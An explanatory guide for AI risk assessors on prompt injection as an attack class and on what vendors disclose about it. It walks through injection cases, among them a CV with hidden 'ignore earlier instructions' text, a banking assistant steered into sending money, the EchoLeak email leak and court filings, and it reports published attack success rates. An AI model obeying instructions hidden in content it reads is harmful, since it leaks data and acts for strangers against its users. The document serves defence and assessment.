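# Undocumented attack classes in AI risk assessments, and the disclosure of security limitations in AI products

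## Attack classes, prompt injection and the terms of a risk assessment

An AI risk assessment is a judgement about what could go wrong when an organisation, the deployer, uses an AI product, how likely that is and how much harm it would cause. The assessor is the person or team who makes this judgement for the deployer. Much of the assessor's material comes from the vendor, the company that sells the product and that may have built it on another company's model. The vendor supplies security papers, audit reports and administrator guides, and the assessor checks them against a list of known threats. An undocumented attack class is a publicly known kind of attack that could plainly affect the product but that the vendor has not addressed in writing.

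In a hypothetical case, a firm of 400 people wants to buy an assistant that runs on a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind ChatGPT. The assistant reads the firm's email and documents, answers questions about them and can send messages. The vendor's documents cover encryption, access control and audits, and the assessor finds no problems in these areas. They don't mention prompt injection, which is probably the best-known attack on such products. The vendor may have tested for it and kept the results private, or may never have considered it. The assessor cannot tell which, but still has to give the product a rating.

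### A class of attack and a single flaw

An attack class is a family of attacks that exploit the same weakness. A flaw is one occurrence of that weakness in one product. SQL injection is a familiar example of an attack class, named after the language software uses to query databases. Suppose a web page asks for a surname, and the site's code inserts whatever the visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can get the database to run it, and may be able to read or change all its data.

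Security professionals catalogue classes of weakness separately from individual vulnerabilities. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists classes, including SQL injection (CWE-89), while the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) gives a number to each vulnerability in a specific product. A vendor can patch one of these vulnerabilities but not the whole class, because any developer who inserts user input, such as a surname, directly into an SQL command creates the weakness again.

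An attack class shrinks when developers change how they build software. Against SQL injection, they adopted parameterised queries, in which the developer fixes the form of the command in advance and passes the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data whatever it contains. Even so, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an alert in March 2024, after attackers had exploited SQL injection flaws in a file-transfer application and affected thousands of organisations. CISA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) dates the availability of parameterised queries in MySQL, a widely used database, to 2004, but describes SQL injection as a persistent class of defect in commercial software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C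 for the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is more optimistic, saying that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare in websites.

Both accounts may be right despite their apparent conflict, because commercial software and websites are different populations and neither source gives a count. On either account, the attack class kept causing damage for years after a complete fix was available to any developer.

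### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that an LLM receives. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Sources such as the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection* usually divide it by how the text arrives. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides it in something the model will read later, such as a web page, a document or an email. A direct attack on the invented assistant requires an employee or somebody using an employee's account, but anyone with an address to write to can attempt an indirect one.

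The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and people who discussed it early on assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake (2023) described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat, by placing instructions in data that the systems were likely to retrieve.

David C gives the example of a recruitment tool that instructs an LLM to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. A human reader would not see this text, but the model receives it with the rest of the CV and may act on it, even though the candidate has never had access to the recruiter's system.

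The damage in that case is a bad shortlist. *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, an earlier NCSC post by David C, describes a case closer to the email assistant, because the model can act. A bank gives its customers an assistant that can also carry out instructions about their money. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request with an injection hidden in the reference field. Later the customer asks whether spending is up this month. When the assistant reads through the transactions to answer, the hidden text causes it to send money to the attacker, even though the customer has done nothing careless.

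That was a thought experiment in 2023, but something like it has since happened in email. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker make the assistant give away confidential data by sending a single email, which the recipient did not even have to open. Researchers exposed the flaw and it is now closed, but other attacks of this class are still possible. In *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, an October 2026 article on the French technology site Clubic, François Deruty of the security company Sekoia said that defences have adapted since EchoLeak but that the principle remains valid.

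Attempting prompt injection also takes little skill. Smith also recounts a Connecticut lawsuit in which a claimant without a lawyer hid instructions in white text in his court filings, directing any AI system that reviewed them to agree with him. The court said it did not use AI to review filings, but he still lost his electronic filing privileges. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that Barracuda, a security company, had found phishing emails meant to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users.

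### Why no patch closes the class

David C's 2025 post argues that it is dangerous to treat prompt injection as another form of SQL injection, as if the industry only had to find an equivalent of the parameterised query. Much of an assessor's reasoning about a silent vendor depends on this argument.

Defences against SQL injection work because the database already handles instructions and data differently. The engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A parameterised query enforces this distinction.

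An LLM has no such separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the text of an incoming email as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. It processes them all in the same way, by predicting the token most likely to come next. A developer can write in the prompt that everything below a certain line is data, but that sentence is also part of the sequence, so it influences the prediction without guaranteeing that the model will treat the text below the line as data.

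So language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. Developers cannot send the email through a separate channel that the model would never treat as a source of instructions. They can train a model to prioritise its real instructions, mark outside content as data, or run a detector over that content. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but sees them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. Filters that look for known phrases are the least effective, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

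David C proposes replacing the SQL comparison with an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that somebody with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". If the LLM can use tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the invented assistant, that means assuming that any stranger who can email the firm might search its mail and send messages from it. Security agencies from five countries use the same concept in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which gives an email assistant with write access to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions.

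Some risk will remain whichever product the deployer buys, and the people responsible for managing it have to know that. If the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for an LLM.

The second step of the argument is open to question, because a model that only predicts tokens might still learn to tell instructions from data with near-perfect reliability. Training gives models many distinctions that nobody built in by hand. The argument shows only that nothing guarantees the boundary, and David C accordingly forecasts a "good chance" that no full cure will come. How close training gets to a boundary has to be measured.

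Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how models internally represent the source of a piece of text. Developers label each part of a prompt by source, and the label is supposed to determine how much authority that part has. In the models studied, the style of the text outweighed the label, so a model could misidentify the source. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. These results cover particular models, and a better training method could change them, but they suggest that the missing boundary is a practical weakness as well as a theoretical one.

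The attack success rate, the share of attempts that work, fell for some models in 2026. But a low rate is much less reassuring when an attacker can retry for free. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranks first for the third year running in the August 2026 list of LLM risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. On recorded incidents alone, it would miss the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but practitioners who overrated the threat would likely give the same explanation, and incident counts cannot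 show which is true. An assessor should not treat a short public record as proof of safety, or first place on the list as a measure of frequency.

### Risk terms, applied to the email assistant

People use the terms of risk assessment loosely. The table defines each term and illustrates it with a line about the invented product.

| Term | Meaning | In the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How probable it is that the harm occurs | Any outsider can put text in front of the model by sending an email; how often the model would act on it is unknown |
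| Impact | How much harm follows if it does | Confidential mail leaves the firm, or a client receives a false message from it |
| Control | A safeguard that lowers likelihood or impact | An employee approves each message before it goes out |
| Inherent risk | The risk before anyone counts a safeguard | A stranger's email could steer a system that reads the firm's mail and can send messages |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after the safeguards for which there is evidence | With approval in place, hidden text could still distort a summary, or slip a bad message past a hurried employee |
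| Risk owner | The person who must see that the organisation deals with the risk | The director whose department will use the assistant, for instance |

Likelihood and impact are both high here because the email assistant has, by design, all three properties of what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, drew on the trifecta at a conference in June 2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Fogel works for a security vendor and has an interest in the problem looking large, but he also qualified the rule by citing research in which attacks succeeded with only two of the properties present.

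Residual risk is the term most likely to mislead. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. A hasty assessor might therefore subtract every safeguard in the vendor's documents. Encryption protects the mail from eavesdroppers, but the assistant has to read the mail in plain form to do its job. Audits confirm that the vendor operates the controls the auditor examined, which may not include any against prompt injection. Access control reduces the impact a little if it limits which mailboxes the assistant can open. The residual risk of prompt injection after all the documented safeguards is therefore not far below the inherent risk, however good those safeguards are against the threats they were meant for. Most safeguards that would lower it further are outside the model, such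 as the isolation, oversight and tight access controls that the NCSC urged in August 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

The distinction affects who does what next. IANS Research's *Risk Management Terminology for InfoSec Teams* (2026) advises firms to rank risks by what remains after existing safeguards, and to give every risk an owner and a decision-maker. The assessor normally has neither role. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide, before deploying an AI agent, who owns the system, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

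### Two senses of disclosure

"Disclosure" has two meanings in this field. A limitation disclosure is a vendor's statement to customers of a weakness that it knows of and has not removed. For the email assistant it might be a paragraph in the administrator guide warning that text in incoming mail can influence what the assistant does, with advice on which features to switch off. Vulnerability disclosure is a process that runs the other way at first: a finder reports a flaw to the vendor, the vendor has a chance to repair it, and the flaw later becomes public. (OWASP's list adds a third usage, "sensitive information disclosure", which simply means that a system has leaked confidential data.)

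The two senses are nearly the same for SQL injection. In its alert, CISA asks manufacturers to track the classes of vulnerability in their software and disclose them to customers through CVE records, each labelled with the correct CWE class. A customer who reads several years of a vendor's records can see which mistakes its developers keep making, and each record normally describes a flaw the vendor can fix permanently.

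A public record of a prompt injection flaw like EchoLeak shows customers that one route into one product existed and is now closed. It doesn't show whether an outsider's email can still steer the assistant by another route. The vendor of the invented assistant could therefore handle reported flaws promptly and honestly, publish every repair, and still not give its customers a limitation disclosure on prompt injection.

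## What vendors are expected to disclose

As of December 2026, no law clearly requires the vendor of the email assistant to tell its customers about prompt injection. The European Union has adopted two sets of rules that come close to requiring it, but neither applies until December 2027, and each covers only some products. Voluntary standards recommend more disclosure. An assessor has to distinguish between law, standards and custom, because a vendor can easily dismiss a finding that it broke a rule it isn't bound by.

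### The AI Act

In the EU's AI Act, the rules for high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness, come closest to requiring a limitation disclosure. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must supply instructions for use that state the level of cybersecurity for which it has tested the system, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The provider of a high-risk system that reads text from outsiders probably could not comply without mentioning prompt injection.

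Article 15 covers security itself, requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists several attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It does not name prompt injection, but its general wording seems broad enough to include it.

Both articles were due to apply to the first high-risk systems in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products covered by other EU safety laws (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time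 to publish the standards that providers will follow.

These rules would probably not cover the email assistant even after 2027, because a general office assistant is not among the listed high-risk uses. But if the firm used the assistant to rank CVs that arrive by email, it might turn the product into a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The firm would then have to provide a statement about security, which it could hardly write without the vendor's help.

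One duty in the Act already covers the assistant. Both the firm and the vendor must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, as Data Protection Report explains. A vendor can meet this duty by training its staff, without telling its customers anything.

Since August 2025, a separate rule, Article 53, has required providers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build products on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, and information about its training data. The annex does not require security test results. Many openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation requirement.

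If the assistant's vendor uses another company's model, the vendor may be entitled to an account of that model's limitations. Article 53 gives the 400-person firm, as the vendor's customer, no right to see what the vendor received.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software "products with digital elements". From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must give users the information listed in its Annex II. Under point 5, this includes any known or foreseeable circumstance, in normal use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. That would likely include an incoming email being able to steer an assistant with access to the whole mailbox.

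Whether the duty applies to the invented product depends on how employees open it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that the Act covers apps installed on a phone and browser extensions, but normally not web applications that people use only through a browser. For an installed app, the Act also covers the remote processing the app needs to function, if the vendor designed that processing or is responsible for it. Recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so a model rented from another company might not be covered even if the app is.

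Only the customer with the installed app could expect the warning. This is odd from a security point of view, because hidden text in an email reaches the model the same way whether the employee reads the summary in the app or in a browser tab.

According to Recital 12, a different law, Directive (EU) 2022/2555 (NIS2), applies to software as a service. NIS2 mainly concerns the security of the provider's own operations and incident reporting, but its Article 23 also requires providers, where applicable, to tell customers what they can do about a significant cyber threat that may affect them. A regulator might read that to include prompt injection, but the provision fits an emerging threat better than a permanent weakness.

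Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 come under the Annex II duty only if somebody substantially modifies them, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. The Commission's July 2026 guidance suggests what might count as a substantial modification, though the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* notes that the guidance is non-binding. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that materially alters data flows or adds externally reachable interfaces in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment. Adding an AI assistant to an old email program could well do both.

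A warning might not be enough. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under the guidance, manufacturers must sufficiently address the residual risk before they sell a product, even though nobody can eliminate cybersecurity risk entirely. If the available measures cannot do this, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For the email assistant, that might mean requiring an employee's approval before it sends messages.

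Since 11 September 2026, the CRA has required manufacturers to report severe incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, including for products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, an early warning is due within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Under Article 14(8), manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the harm.

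These duties apply to specific events. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out that a newly found vulnerability does not trigger mandatory notification without evidence that anyone has maliciously exploited it. If researchers found a flaw like EchoLeak in an installed version of the assistant before any attacker did, the vendor could repair it without notifying anyone under this rule. If an attacker had already used it to extract a client's mail, the vendor would have to report it and tell the affected users. The vendor would not owe users a general statement about prompt injection in either case.

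### Liability and personal data

The new Product Liability Directive sets out liability for damage that defective products cause to natural persons, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Software counts as a product even when a company supplies it as an online service, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). So the directive could cover the browser-only assistant that falls outside the CRA.

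The directive creates no duty to publish limitations, but it increases the legal risk of withholding evidence in court. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes Germany's new act, under which a defendant that fails to comply faces a presumption that its product is defective. The order can cover documents that the defendant must first compile from existing information. German courts can also order third parties such as suppliers to disclose evidence, but a supplier's refusal does not create the presumption.

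Applying this presumption in a risk assessment would be a mistake, because it applies to a defendant that disobeys a court order. A vendor that leaves a subject out of its administrator guide has not disobeyed any order.

The directive would also do little for the 400-person firm, since only natural persons can claim. An employee or client might have a claim, but the directive covers the typical harm from prompt injection poorly. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists the destruction or corruption of data among the losses covered, unless the data was used exclusively for professional purposes. An attacker who makes the assistant forward an email has copied data without destroying or corrupting it. A person whose medical details leaked might instead claim for medically recognised psychological harm.

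Some national laws are not ready either. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December, five days before the deadline, that Ireland had not published even a draft of its law. The United Kingdom is further behind, with its Law Commission consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

In Europe, the firm's best legal basis for requesting information may be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The firm's email contains personal data, and the vendor processes it on the firm's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract that obliges the vendor to give the firm the information needed to show that the vendor meets its obligations, including those on security. The firm could reasonably ask about prompt injection on that basis. It is less certain that the vendor would have to share its test results, and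 the vendor would not have to publish anything.

### United States law

US federal law has no general requirement that AI vendors disclose their products' weaknesses. The nearest equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement, an omission can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decision.

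In a 1984 case against International Harvester, the Commission distinguished between vendors that tell half-truths and vendors that say nothing. The company's tractors could spray hot fuel when a farmer loosened the fuel cap. The Commission held that a half-truth is deceptive because leaving out a fact makes what the seller does say misleading. Pure silence on a subject is generally not deceptive, but the Commission still found the company's failure to warn adequately unfair.

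The vendor's silence on prompt injection looks like a pure omission if the assistant's security paper only describes the encryption. But if the vendor promises in the paper that outsiders cannot reach the customer's data, the omission makes that promise misleading. An assessor should therefore copy the vendor's broadest security claims word for word, since they matter more here than what the vendor leaves out.

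Unfairness would be harder to prove. It requires substantial injury that customers could not reasonably have avoided, and a vendor could reply that prompt injection is public knowledge. The firm could not bring the case itself, because only the Commission enforces Section 5. Many states have consumer protection laws that allow private claims, but the protection they give business customers varies.

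State laws on frontier AI do not require the vendor of an office product to tell customers that an email could manipulate the product. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models and concern catastrophic risk from those models. California's threshold is an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

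### Standards and custom

The clearest written expectation is in a voluntary standard, TS 104 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in April 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, and ETSI has since turned it into a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. Under the standard, a developer that identifies a security threat it cannot resolve must tell the system operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the system. The operator must then tell end users about the risk, its possible impact and what they should do. Another provision calls for guidance on appropriate use that covers limitations and potential failure modes.

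The wording suits prompt injection well because it deals specifically with threats that developers cannot remove. For the email assistant, the vendor would have to inform the firm, and the firm would have to inform its employees. But "must" binds only companies that choose to follow the standard. A vendor that has never claimed to conform breaks no promise by staying silent. If a vendor claims to conform but doesn't disclose the threat, the assessor can point out that its documents contradict its claim.

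NIST's voluntary generative AI profile, published in July 2024, lists direct and indirect prompt injection as security risks. It suggests that organisations test for them by having people attack the system, document risks, and communicate about impacts more broadly. Most of its suggestions concern internal record-keeping and risk management, so it better supports asking whether a vendor has tested than insisting that the vendor publish the results.

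Industry custom is even weaker. Developers of the leading models usually publish system cards, which report how they tested a model and where it fell short, but companies that build products on those models have no equally common document. Any organisation may still impose additional requirements on the products it buys, as recital 13 of the European Union's CRA confirms.

### How much a vendor should say

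Vendors have good reason to disclose little, because a detailed account of a weakness can help attackers. The CRA therefore lets manufacturers, in justified cases, delay publishing details of a repaired vulnerability until users have had the chance to install the patch. When no remedy exists, it requires the authorities who receive a report to share it under strict security protocols with those who need to know. A vendor might fairly question whether it should publish a weakness that has no patch.

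What vendors should disclose depends on whether the information concerns an attack class or a specific flaw. Prompt injection is already on OWASP's public list, so a vendor tells attackers nothing new by admitting that the class exists. The exact text that recently got past the vendor's filter would help an attacker, and customers don't need it. They need to know the class, the functions it affects and how often it worked in tests, and the vendor can disclose all of this without publishing a working attack. The CRA is consistent with this division, since it restricts disclosure of the details of unpatched vulnerabilities but requires manufacturers to warn users of circumstances that create significant risk.

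Whether vendors should disclose measured attack success rates is a harder question than whether they should name the attack class. Revealing that attacks through shared documents work more often than attacks through email saves attackers some effort, but anyone who can buy the product can find this out by testing it. Customers gain more, because they can switch off document access or keep the product out of sensitive folders. A vendor that is about to fix a particularly weak route has a good reason to wait a few weeks before publishing that route's success rate.

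The other objection to disclosure is liability. A written statement proves that the vendor knew of the weakness, and a claimant's lawyer will quote it. Article 17(4) of the CRA provides that merely notifying the authorities does not increase a manufacturer's liability, but this doesn't extend to statements made to customers. A warning may not protect the vendor either, because a recital to the Product Liability Directive states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

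Even so, silence protects the vendor less than it may appear to. Liability under the directive does not depend on fault, so a claimant need not prove what the vendor knew, and a court can order the vendor to produce its test records anyway. In a US case about a misleading security claim, evidence that the vendor knew of the weakness and left it out would probably hurt the vendor more than a clear warning would have. The risk of liability is therefore a better reason to draft disclosures carefully, and perhaps have a lawyer review them, than to say nothing.

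A better objection to publishing an attack success rate on its own is that it discourages thorough testing. A vendor that hires skilled testers and lets them adapt their attacks will report a higher rate than one that tries a list of well-known phrases. Buyers who compared only the rates would punish the more thorough vendor, and other vendors would learn to test badly. Publishing the test method with the result fixes this by letting customers see how hard the testers tried.

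### Whether a generic weakness needs restating

Some vendors may accept all this and still see no need for a statement of their own. They might argue that every product built on a language model is exposed to prompt injection to some degree, just as every email program can receive fraudulent messages, and that nobody expects an email program's manual to explain fraud. They might also argue that customers would stop reading the statement if every AI product carried the same one.

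An informed assessor learns nothing new from a sentence such as "AI systems may be vulnerable to prompt injection". For a simple tool that summarises text an employee pastes in, and cannot access other data or take actions, a link to a general explanation might be enough.

The argument fails for the email assistant because the assistant's risk depends on product-specific details. The assessor cannot learn from a general explanation whether the assistant reads attachments, whether it can send messages without approval, or which safeguards the vendor has added. Experiments by Ye and colleagues also showed that the chance of success varies widely. SQL injection is at least as generic, yet CISA asks manufacturers to disclose it in their own products.

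A vendor can shorten its statement by linking to a public explanation of the attack class or to the model developer's system card, but neither can replace the part about the vendor's own product. The developer tested a model, perhaps with different tools and without the vendor's filters, so the attack success rate it measured may be higher or lower than the rate for the vendor's assistant.

### A model disclosure for the email assistant

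A useful limitation disclosure can fit on one page. The example below is for the invented assistant, and its figures are also invented. It gives two success rates because an attacker can send more than one email. It also lists what the vendor has not measured, which an assessor would otherwise have to guess. It omits the wording of the successful attacks and the detector's rules because customers don't need either to act on the disclosure.

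| Part | Statement to customers |
|---|---|
| Attack class | Indirect prompt injection. Text in an email or document can make the assistant follow the instructions of the person who wrote it. The vendor has reduced this risk but cannot remove it. |
| Affected functions | Summarising email, answering questions about email and documents, and drafting and sending messages. The assistant can read every mailbox and folder that the administrator has connected. |
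| Test method | An outside team wrote 500 scenarios in which an email or document contained hostile instructions. The testers made up to ten attempts at each and could change the wording after a failure. The detector was on, and approval of outgoing messages was off. |
| Result | The attack worked on the first attempt in 14 scenarios (2.8%) and within ten attempts in 61 (12.2%). In 22 of those 61, the assistant sent confidential text to an outside address. In the other 39, it gave the employee a false summary or answer. |
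| Safeguards | A detector scans incoming text. By default, an employee must approve each outgoing message. Approval would have held back the 22 messages as drafts, but the vendor has not measured how often employees would approve such drafts. Approval does not prevent false summaries. |
| What the customer must do | Keep approval on. Connect only the mailboxes and folders that the assistant needs, and leave out those with legal or personnel files. Tell employees to check the original email before they act on a summary about payments or passwords. Review the log of outgoing messages each week. |
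| Date | Tested from 12 to 23 October 2026 on version 4.2. Published on 4 December 2026. The vendor will repeat the test and update this statement when it changes the model or gives the assistant a new tool, and by 30 April 2027 at the latest. |

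## Finding and reading what a vendor has published

The vendor of the email assistant has not supplied a page like the one above. The assessor has seen only the documents that came with the sales offer, so the vendor may still have documented prompt injection for this product elsewhere. A warning could be in a help article about a single feature, or in the rules the vendor sets for outside security researchers. If the assessor reports that the vendor has written nothing about it and the vendor replies with a link, the firm's managers will have reason to doubt the rest of the assessment.

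### Where to look

The search starts with documents about the product itself and moves outwards.

1. Product documentation includes administrator guides, help articles and pages for developers. Vendors often place a warning next to the feature that creates the risk, so the assessor should read the pages on connecting a mailbox, opening shared documents and sending messages, as well as any notice attached to a beta feature.
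2. Security or trust pages usually hold certificates, audit summaries and sometimes a summary of a penetration test, in which hired testers attack the product. The scope of that test shows whether they attacked the assistant or only the website around it. These pages often list subprocessors, the other companies that handle customers' data, and the list may show whose model the product uses. Some vendors release fuller documents only under a confidentiality agreement, so the assessor should ask for them.
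3. The system card of the underlying model is the likeliest place to find measured attack success rates. The assessor needs the card for the exact model and version, which the vendor may have to confirm.
4. Advisories and CVE entries cover only individual flaws like EchoLeak. An empty result means little, because a company that runs the software on its own servers can often repair a flaw without issuing a record.
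5. Release notes may mention a new filter. They also show when the vendor changed the model or gave the assistant a new tool or data source, and any of these changes can make an earlier test result out of date.
6. The reporting policy tells outsiders which flaws the vendor wants to hear about. If it lists prompt injection, even as something the vendor will not accept reports on, the vendor has at least considered the attack. Customers still learn nothing from it about what protects them.

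A search for "prompt injection" alone will miss some of what vendors publish, because they also write about untrusted content, malicious instructions, and attacks on connectors, which are the links through which an assistant reads outside accounts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its results for direct injection under "instruction hierarchy". Definitions also vary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses "prompt injection" only for instructions hidden in material that the model fetches while it works, so its figures cover only the indirect form.

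The assessor should record each place searched, the date and the search terms, and keep a copy of anything relevant, because vendors revise these documents. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and amended it on three later dates that month. Its July card for GPT-5.6 gave scores against known attacks only. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that on 3 August OpenAI added results for attacks written by an automated attacker and hidden in material such as emails and uploaded files. An assessor who read the card only in July would have missed the results most relevant to an email assistant.

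Suppose the assessor finds no mention of the attack in the vendor's documents under any of these names, but the vendor lists a large model developer as a subprocessor. That developer's system card includes a page of percentages on prompt injection. The assessor has to work out what those percentages mean for the vendor's product.

### Four disclosures from spring 2026

VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what four leading developers had published about prompt injection by late spring 2026. It found no common standard of measurement.

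Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 ran to 244 pages and covered tool use, coding, computer use and web browsing. In the browser tests, professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts with the safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. In the coding tests, an automated attacker succeeded in 7.03% of attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. Anthropic acknowledged in the card that the coding results were worse than those for the earlier Opus 4.7.

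OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 contains one short section on the subject and one test, which used known attacks through connectors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, compared with 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from about 2 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called the analysis inadequate, arguing that 99.8% is too high a score for a realistic test and that OpenAI had not described exactly what it was measuring.

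Google claimed that Gemini 3 had become more resistant but gave no figure. Meta published test results for LlamaFirewall, a set of safeguards that developers can put around a model. Combining two of these safeguards cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, from 17.6% with no defence to 1.75%.

So two of the four developers had published a result for a model, one had published a result for add-on safeguards, and one had published none. VentureBeat considers Anthropic's 31.5% the most solid evidence of the four, and this seems right, although a buyer who ranked the developers by their figures would put Anthropic last. The 31.5% came from a difficult test, and Anthropic published enough of the method for a reader to see that. OpenAI's 0.963 came from attacks that it already knew about, and the real rate against a determined attacker could be far worse.

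A developer may publish different figures for the same model. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 lists GPT-5.5 at 1.000 on attacks through connectors, but GPT-5.5's own card listed it at 0.963. The two figures may come from different versions of GPT-5.5, since OpenAI cautions in the Astra card that comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it tested at launch.

### The later cards of 2026

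Both companies published better results in the summer and autumn. The table gives the main figures from the Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra cards, alongside those for the models they replaced. It shows OpenAI's robustness scores converted to attack success rates, so lower is better throughout.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing, no safeguards, share of attempts | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
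| Browsing, strongest safeguards, share of attempts | Opus 4.8: 0.08% | Opus 5: 0% |
| Coding, no safeguards, share of attempts | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Coding, with safeguards, share of attempts | Opus 4.8: 2.09% | Opus 5: 0.18% |
| OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks, success within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
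| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks, success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |

Each row compares two models under roughly the same conditions, and every row shows an improvement. Comparisons between rows are much less safe.

The developers also dropped several older tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum to be distinguished. OpenAI retired two, including the connector test that had been its entire disclosure for GPT-5.5. The other used stronger attacks through search and function calls, and as recently as July OpenAI reported a score of only 0.910 on it for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic retired a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming for the same reason. Retiring an easy test is sensible, but it means an assessor can no longer follow one measure across several generations of a model.

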